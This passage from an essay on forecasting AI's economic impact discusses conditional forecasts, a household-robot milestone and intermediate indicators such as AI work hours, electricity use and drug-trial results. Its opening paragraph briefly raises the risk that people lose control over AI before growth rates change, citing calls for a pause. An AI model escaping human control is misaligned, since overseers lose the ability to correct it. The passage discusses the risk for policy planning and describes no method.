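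The most important objection for safety is timing, because measuring a five-year growth rate takes five years of data and the survey's long-term questions will not have answers until 2050. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build a superhuman researcher within about a year, and calls for a pause or a substantial slowdown before they do. If people could lose control over AI before the growth rate changes, as Mowshowitz fears, officials who wait for an impact milestone will act too late.

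This is a good argument against using growth as a warning sign, but it supports forecasting ability and impact separately, since officials can act on capability milestones only if somebody forecasts them directly. The risk of separate forecasts is that officials may pay attention to the one that would require less action, which at present is the economists' 2.5%.

### Conditional forecasts and early signs

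Conditional forecasts separate the question of ability from the question of impact while still allowing for a link between them. However, nobody can score them if the condition is never met. The economists' own estimates imply an 86% chance that their forecasts for rapid progress will never be tested. Karger and colleagues reduce this problem by asking about all three scenarios, since the panel in 2030 has to choose one of them.

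Choosing between the rapid and slow scenarios may be difficult, because AI could do mathematics as well as the rapid scenario requires and housework no better than in the slow one. Narrower conditions would be easier to judge. Karger and colleagues also asked about one that bears directly on the slow physical tasks, which is whether anyone will be selling a household robot by the end of 2030 that can do at least four of five chores as well as the median person, succeeding more than 99% of the time. The chores are filling and emptying the dishwasher, doing the laundry, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. A forecaster could give one growth rate for a world with such a robot and another for a world with highly capable software but no such robot.

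An ability's final effects can take a long time to appear, so it helps to track intermediate indicators. These measure the steps in between, such as how much people use AI at work. The table shows what the economists expected for three of these indicators by 2030.

| | Recent level | Slow progress | All things considered | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours in which people use generative AI | 3.35% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 24.2% |
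| Share of US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Yearly growth in labour productivity | 1.94% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Together, the rows can distinguish between explanations that GDP alone cannot. If people use AI for a quarter of their working hours and productivity still grows by 2% a year, slow adoption will no longer explain the result well, and bottlenecks or poor measurement will be more likely causes. If AI can do far more than it could in 2025 but people use it for only 8% of their hours, slow adoption is limiting its impact.

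Each indicator can mislead on its own. Electricity use measures what companies spend on AI, and that spending could be a mistake. The hours are workers' own estimates, and people can use a tool for hours without getting more done, as the trial with experienced programmers showed.

Medicine already has intermediate indicators. Forecasters could make two predictions of the share of AI-designed drugs that will pass Phase 2 trials by 2032, one assuming that structure prediction keeps improving and the other assuming that AI also becomes much better at choosing which protein to target. Companies will report Phase 2 results years before anyone can count the approved medicines. Most ordinary drugs fail at that stage, so even a moderate improvement would be visible.
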